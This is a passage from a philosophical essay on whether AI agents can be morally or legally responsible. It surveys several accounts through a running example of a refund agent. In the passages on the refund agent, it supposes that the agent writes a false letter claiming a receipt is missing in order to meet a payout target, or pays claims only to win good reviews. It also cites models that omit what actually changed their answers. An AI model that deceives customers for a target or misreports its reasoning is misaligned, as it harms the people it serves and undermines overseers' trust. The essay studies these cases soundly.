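Suppose a clerk cheats a customer for a bonus. We may call him dishonest, ask him why he thought the bonus was worth it, and be angry that he cared so little about her. Usually all three responses are appropriate, but sometimes only some of them are. Someone incapable of regard for others might still have a cruel character and be able to explain his choices, so the first two responses could be appropriate even if anger was not.

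Daniel Tigard applies this scheme to machines. In his view, an artificial agent that had any one of the three features would be responsible in that respect. This makes it easier for a machine to be responsible, but only in a limited way.

Of the three kinds of responsibility, the refund agent is most likely to have answerability, because the customer can ask why it refused. Her question is very close to Anscombe's "Why?", so the classical account already includes much of this kind of responsibility. But the agent's reply must give the judgement it acted on, and the experiments with hints showed that models often leave out what changed their answers. For attributability, the agent would need a character that stayed fairly stable when its instructions changed. For accountability, it would need to be able to give the customer's interests some weight for their own sake, and an agent that pays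 valid claims only to get good reviews doesn't do that.

Semler's responsible agents are accountable in Shoemaker's sense, and she allows that attributability or answerability might apply to merely deontic agents. What Floridi and Sanders call accountability requires much less than any of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility.

### Keeping to a norm as circumstances change

*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes a test of accountability that does not require us to find beliefs and desires inside a machine. Fleig-Goldstein expects that finding them will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. He argues that an agent can be accountable for breaking a norm if it is committed strongly enough to that norm. Commitment is different from obedience. A driver who is committed to the speed limit may occasionally break it, but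 she accepts criticism and tries to do better.

Fleig-Goldstein identifies commitment by how a system responds when its limits, such as memory or time, change. He calls a system's way of working resource-rational if no other way available within its limits would serve the goal better. A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* for a goal if it remains resource-rational when its limits change. For example, a rule of thumb that works well for a chess program that can look five moves ahead may work badly for one that can look fifty moves ahead. A program with this capacity would change its approach when it became able to look further ahead.

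Engineers could test the refund agent's commitment to paying valid claims by reducing how much text it can read. A committed agent might then search the file for the word "receipt" instead of reading the first few pages and giving up. If the engineers later let it read more, it should go back to checking everything.

A vegan who would eat meat only if she were starving on a desert island has a stronger commitment than one who eats it whenever a restaurant has nothing else. Fleig-Goldstein counts one commitment as stronger than another if the conditions that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. Suppose agent A fails to pay valid claims only when its target is tight, B fails when the target is tight or the file is long, and C fails only when the customer is rude. A is more committed than B, but we can't rank C against either.

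The test can also distinguish giving in from making an exception. Two vegans might both eat meat on the island, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking the rule does not apply to starving people. With more willpower, only the first would refuse the meat. Similarly, the refund agent may be giving in to pressure late in the month, or it may be following the norm "pay valid claims unless the target is at risk". Helping it resist the pressure would improve its conduct only if it was giving in.

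Fleig-Goldstein holds that the right response to a failure depends on the limit that caused it, and especially on whether the agent could overcome that limit. He illustrates this with drivers who miss a speed sign, and the table includes a similar case for the refund agent.

| Limit | Driver misses a speed sign | Agent misses a receipt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Another car was overtaking dangerously | The file was longer than it could take in | Wrong, but not blameworthy |
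| Forgivable | She was upset about work | It skimmed the file, but reads properly once told | Wrong and blameworthy |
| Competence-undermining | She was drunk, for the third time | It apologises each time and goes on skimming | Wrong, but not accountable |

He finds that language models already have weak commitments. GPT-3 often agreed when a user "corrected" it by saying that 3 + 3 = 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to the right answer. But some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another. An apology therefore counts for little unless the system's later behaviour changes.

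The account has some odd results. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it found another power source when unplugged and ordered bread when it had none. He replies that such commitments don't make anything responsible, because they are far too weak and concern the wrong goals. He also accepts that a system that recycles only to deceive people is committed to recycling as a means. By the same reasoning, the agent that wants good reviews is committed to paying valid claims. Engineers could expose its motive by giving it customers who cannot leave reviews, but only if they already suspected that motive.

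The last row of the table is harder to accept. Fleig-Goldstein denies that anyone can be both competent and irredeemably blameworthy, because someone who never adjusts lacks the capacity to adjust. On this view, we may lock such a person up only to protect others. An embezzler who knew exactly why stealing was wrong, and kept doing it for thirty years, would then be less to blame than a colleague who stole once and reformed, though most of us would think the embezzler was more to blame.

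### Starting from the practice of blame

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) suggest asking how far we should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, rather than looking for the capacities that make something a moral agent. They reviewed the debate about machines and found that participants used "moral agency" and "responsibility" in so many ways that they were often not disagreeing about the same thing. They also found that the debate gave little help to anyone who had to decide how to treat an actual machine.

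This question has intermediate answers. People might share responsibility with a machine they work alongside, as Nyholm suggests, or gradually give more responsibility to a machine that learns, as we do with children. How much we gave it would depend on the value of its work and the harm it could do. Behdadi and Munthe also suggest that, when we are unsure whether a machine is a moral agent, we should err towards treating it as one, because excluding a real moral agent would be worse than including something that is not one. But including a machine by mistake could let its makers escape blame, as Véliz warned.

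Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge a "demarcation problem", which is that any criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some people who should be included. This brings back much of the old question, because if the shop wants to treat the refund agent differently from the fixed-rule program, it has to point to a relevant difference between them. The obvious candidates are autonomy, responsiveness to reasons and moral understanding. They accept that we can still use these ideas as ethical reasons for including or excluding a machine, but not as parts of a definition.

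Gogoshin also starts from our practices, following the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), Strawson approached responsibility through the reactions we have to one another, such as resentment and gratitude. On the usual reading, to be responsible is to be a fitting target of these reactions.

Gogoshin asks what these reactions require of their target. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The man already knew he had promised, so he doesn't learn from the resentment why breaking the promise was wrong. But resentment hurts, which gives him a further reason to keep his promises. We also seldom ask people why they did the right thing. Gogoshin concludes that our practices require only sensitivity to praise and blame, and that they produce reliable good behaviour. A robot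 would not need even this sensitivity if its design made it behave reliably. If engineers can build a robot that reliably follows moral rules, it will be a morally responsible agent, although not a fully autonomous one.

One objection is that blame is pointless if its target cannot feel guilty. Gogoshin replies that being blameworthy is different from being someone others should blame. For instance, we may think that a dying man treated his brother badly but that nobody should reproach him now.

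That reply seems right, but the account of what blame responds to does not. If the friend finds out that the man stayed away because his daughter was ill, the resentment will probably disappear, although the man's behaviour was the same. Gogoshin rightly says we judge motives from superficial evidence and often get them wrong, but we would hardly bother to revise those judgements if only the behaviour mattered. The view also makes responsibility too easy to acquire. The fixed-rule refund program reliably pays every small claim that comes with a receipt, which may be all that anyone expects of something in its role.

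### Agents that penalties can dissuade

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, also look to practice but conclude that no digital system should count as a moral agent. They write about government offices, which work partly because superiors can reward officials who follow the law and punish those who do not. An agent can take part in such a system only if it can be reliably dissuaded.

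People respond to penalties because they fear losing their freedom, their status and some of their limited time, and nobody can simply switch these fears off. Engineers can easily make software respond to penalties, but its operator or a hacker can remove that response, or delete the memory of a penalty, almost at once. Schmitz and Bryson therefore do not regard deleting a program as punishment, and compare it to swatting a fly.

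Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement an "ethics sink" if it hides a responsibility gap by treating something unsuitable, such as software, as a moral agent. To avoid one, they would keep human accountability clear and make sure that the people who use an AI system can check its work. Naming a human supervisor is not enough. If a shop makes one employee approve a thousand refund letters a day, she may take the blame for a system she had no real chance of controlling. Schmitz and Bryson call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from Madeleine Elish.

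This is good advice for an office. The argument gives us a reason not to rely on punishing software, but it doesn't show that software cannot do wrong. An embezzler with a month to live may have nothing to fear from prison or disgrace, but he is still responsible for what he steals. Schmitz and Bryson could reply that institutions have to rely on what people are generally like. We can also infer little about an agent's act from the fact that someone could later remove its aversion to penalties, if it still had that aversion when it acted.

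### Legal agency

Fourie traces the modern idea of moral agency to Anscombe and Davidson and proposes treating legal agency separately. The distinction goes back to Kant, for whom morality concerns an agent's inner motives and law concerns how one person's choices affect other people's freedom. Legal agency also differs from legal personhood. A legal person can hold rights and duties, while a legal agent can create them by acting. For example, a newborn can own a house but cannot sell it.

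Fourie combines this distinction with two others, between individuals and collectives and between human and non-human agents.

| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional: an adult | Conventional: an adult who signs a contract |
| Human collective | Contested: a nation responsible for past atrocities | Contested: joint authors liable for libel |
| Non-human collective | Contested: a company that is morally to blame | Conventional: a company that is sued |
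| Individual non-human | Controversial: an AI system | Controversial: an animal or an AI system |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but is more open to making some systems legal agents. The best candidates would be highly capable systems whose persistent, independent behaviour nobody could adequately trace to a particular human decision. Their legal agency would add to, not replace, the responsibility of developers, owners and users.

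It is unclear what penalties such an agent could face. If a court fined the refund agent, the shop would presumably pay. Fourie points out that an employee remains a legal agent in her own right while she works for a company. But an employee also has her own money and reputation to lose.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. These have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. Unlike companies, AI agents act without legal status and sometimes without any such person behind them. Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with this, and that the real problem is enforcement.

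### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would leave AI systems without any legal status of their own. Liability often depends on what someone intended, so if AI systems have no intentions, a company might escape liability by giving a person's job to a machine. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin propose that the law either presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or apply an objective standard, such as reasonable care, that does not depend on anyone's actual state of mind. In either case, the people and companies that design and use the system would be responsible, and would owe as much care as if they had employed a person.

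Ayres and Balkin answer the possible objection that it is unfair to ignore a defendant's actual intentions. They argue that when the law does consider intentions, it does so mainly to protect human freedom. If people had to pay for every honest mistake in what they said about politicians, many would say nothing. Current AI programs have no such freedom to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence them.

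This approach makes several earlier distinctions irrelevant to the kettle case. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent intended the customer to believe that her receipt was missing, but her loss was only a side effect. Under Ayres and Balkin's presumption, the law would treat the agent as having intended both, because both were foreseeable. If the shop had taken too little care over the form, it could also be liable for the preset refusal that went out when the agent ran out of room.

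Others would look more closely at what the system did. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, since they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them.

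### Whether these views change the subject

A defender of the classical account can fairly object that much of this answers a different question. Ayres and Balkin tell us who should compensate the customer, not whether the refund agent wronged her. They also assume that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do, which is one of the points in dispute. Schmitz and Bryson define moral agency by what an institution needs, and someone could reject that definition and still accept all of their advice.

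People usually reply that answering the classical question makes no practical difference. Employment law partly supports this. If a human clerk had written the false letter in the course of his job, the shop would normally have been liable for it. The customer's claim against the shop could therefore be much the same whether the writer was a responsible adult, a merely deontic agent or a tool.

But the shop also has to decide what to do next, and the classical notions are useful for that. It would dismiss a clerk who had lied but retrain one who had misread the file. Similarly, it should remove the payout target if the agent wrote the letter to meet that target, and improve the way the agent reads attachments if it overlooked the receipt. To choose between these remedies, the engineers need to know why the agent refused, but not whether it is a moral agent.

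Decisions that do depend on moral agency are harder to find. Even whether to blame the manager may not depend on it. Suppose she set a modest target, tested the system carefully and had no reason to expect false letters. If a human clerk had written them, she could say that he chose to lie. She may not need to say this about the agent, because if she took reasonable care, she is not to blame even if the agent is only a tool. If she was careless, the agent's moral agency would not excuse her, just as a clerk's dishonesty does not excuse a manager who ignored complaints about him.

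The customer's view of what happened does depend on whether the agent could do wrong. If it could, then it lied to her and she has grounds to resent it. If it could not, and everyone at the shop took reasonable care, she lost her money by accident. A refund would repay her in either case, but she still would not know which had happened.
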